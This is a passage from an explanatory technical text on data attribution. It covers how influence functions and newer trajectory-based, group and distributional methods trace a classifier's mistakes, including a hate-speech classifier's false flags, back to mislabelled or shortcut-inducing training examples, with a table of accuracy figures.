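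Larson and Leach found an interaction of this kind. Most pages in their collection are stamped with an identification code that correlates with the page's category. When they erased the codes from the test pages, models that see only the image lost 3.1 to 4.8 points of accuracy, so these models had learned a shortcut. After training on corrected labels, similar models lost only 0.5 to 1.5 points. Part of the difference is due to the corrected test set, which leaves out pages that fit no single category, where the codes had mattered most. On the remaining pages, the original models still lost 2.2 to 3.6 points. The models had mainly used the codes to reproduce labels that the page itself didn't support, so correcting the labels removed much of the benefit of relying on the codes.

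### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Khurana and colleagues suggest influence functions as a more thorough alternative to the keyword search. The idea is to ask how a prediction would change if a particular example had not been in the training data. Let *x* be a post that the model wrongly flags, and let *ℓ*(*θ*, *x*) be the model's loss on the answer "hateful", which is low when the model with parameters *θ* is confident in that answer. The influence of a training example *z* is

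*ℓ*(*θ* without *z*, *x*) − *ℓ*(*θ*, *x*).

If this value is positive, removing *z* would lower the model's confidence that the post is hateful, so *z* contributed to the mistake. The team can then read the examples with the highest values and check their labels against the definition. This could find posts that a keyword search would miss because they share no obvious word with the failed case.

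Calculating the influence exactly would require retraining the classifier once per example, or almost 33,000 times for DGHS. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating the effect of giving an example very slightly more weight.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well newer methods that follow the model through its training steps match real retraining. The researchers left an example out of one training step, completed the training, and compared the actual change with the estimate. Existing methods assume a simpler way of updating the model's parameters than AdamW, which developers use to train most modern models. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence before and after the researchers corrected for AdamW. Each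 range covers three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps.

| Model and data | Existing method | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.02–0.53 | 0.09–0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, and the estimates were best at the lowest learning rates. They got worse as more training followed the step being examined, because small errors accumulate. At the highest learning rate for Llama, the correlation was 0.28, which is too weak for a team to trust the ranking of individual examples.

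Even an exact influence score measures only the effect of removing a single training example. If annotators mislabelled 100 insults to professions, removing one leaves the other 99, and the prediction may hardly change. A team looking for a systematic mistake therefore needs scores for groups of examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a group by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes without it. This suits the problem better, but greater uncertainty doesn't show whether the group had been pushing the model towards the right or wrong answer.

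Randomness in training is another difficulty. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary attribution methods ignore the differences between training runs. They estimate how an example changes the distribution of outputs across runs, and find that some examples change it considerably without necessarily changing the average. If a classifier passes a test with some random seeds and fails it with others, these examples may be worth looking for.

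None of these methods can determine whether a label follows the definition, so somebody still has to read the examples they pick out. They also score only examples that were collected. If a model misses attacks on trans people because only two training tweets have the right label, the problem is that nobody collected enough of these tweets, and counting the tweets with that label is more likely to reveal this than scoring them.
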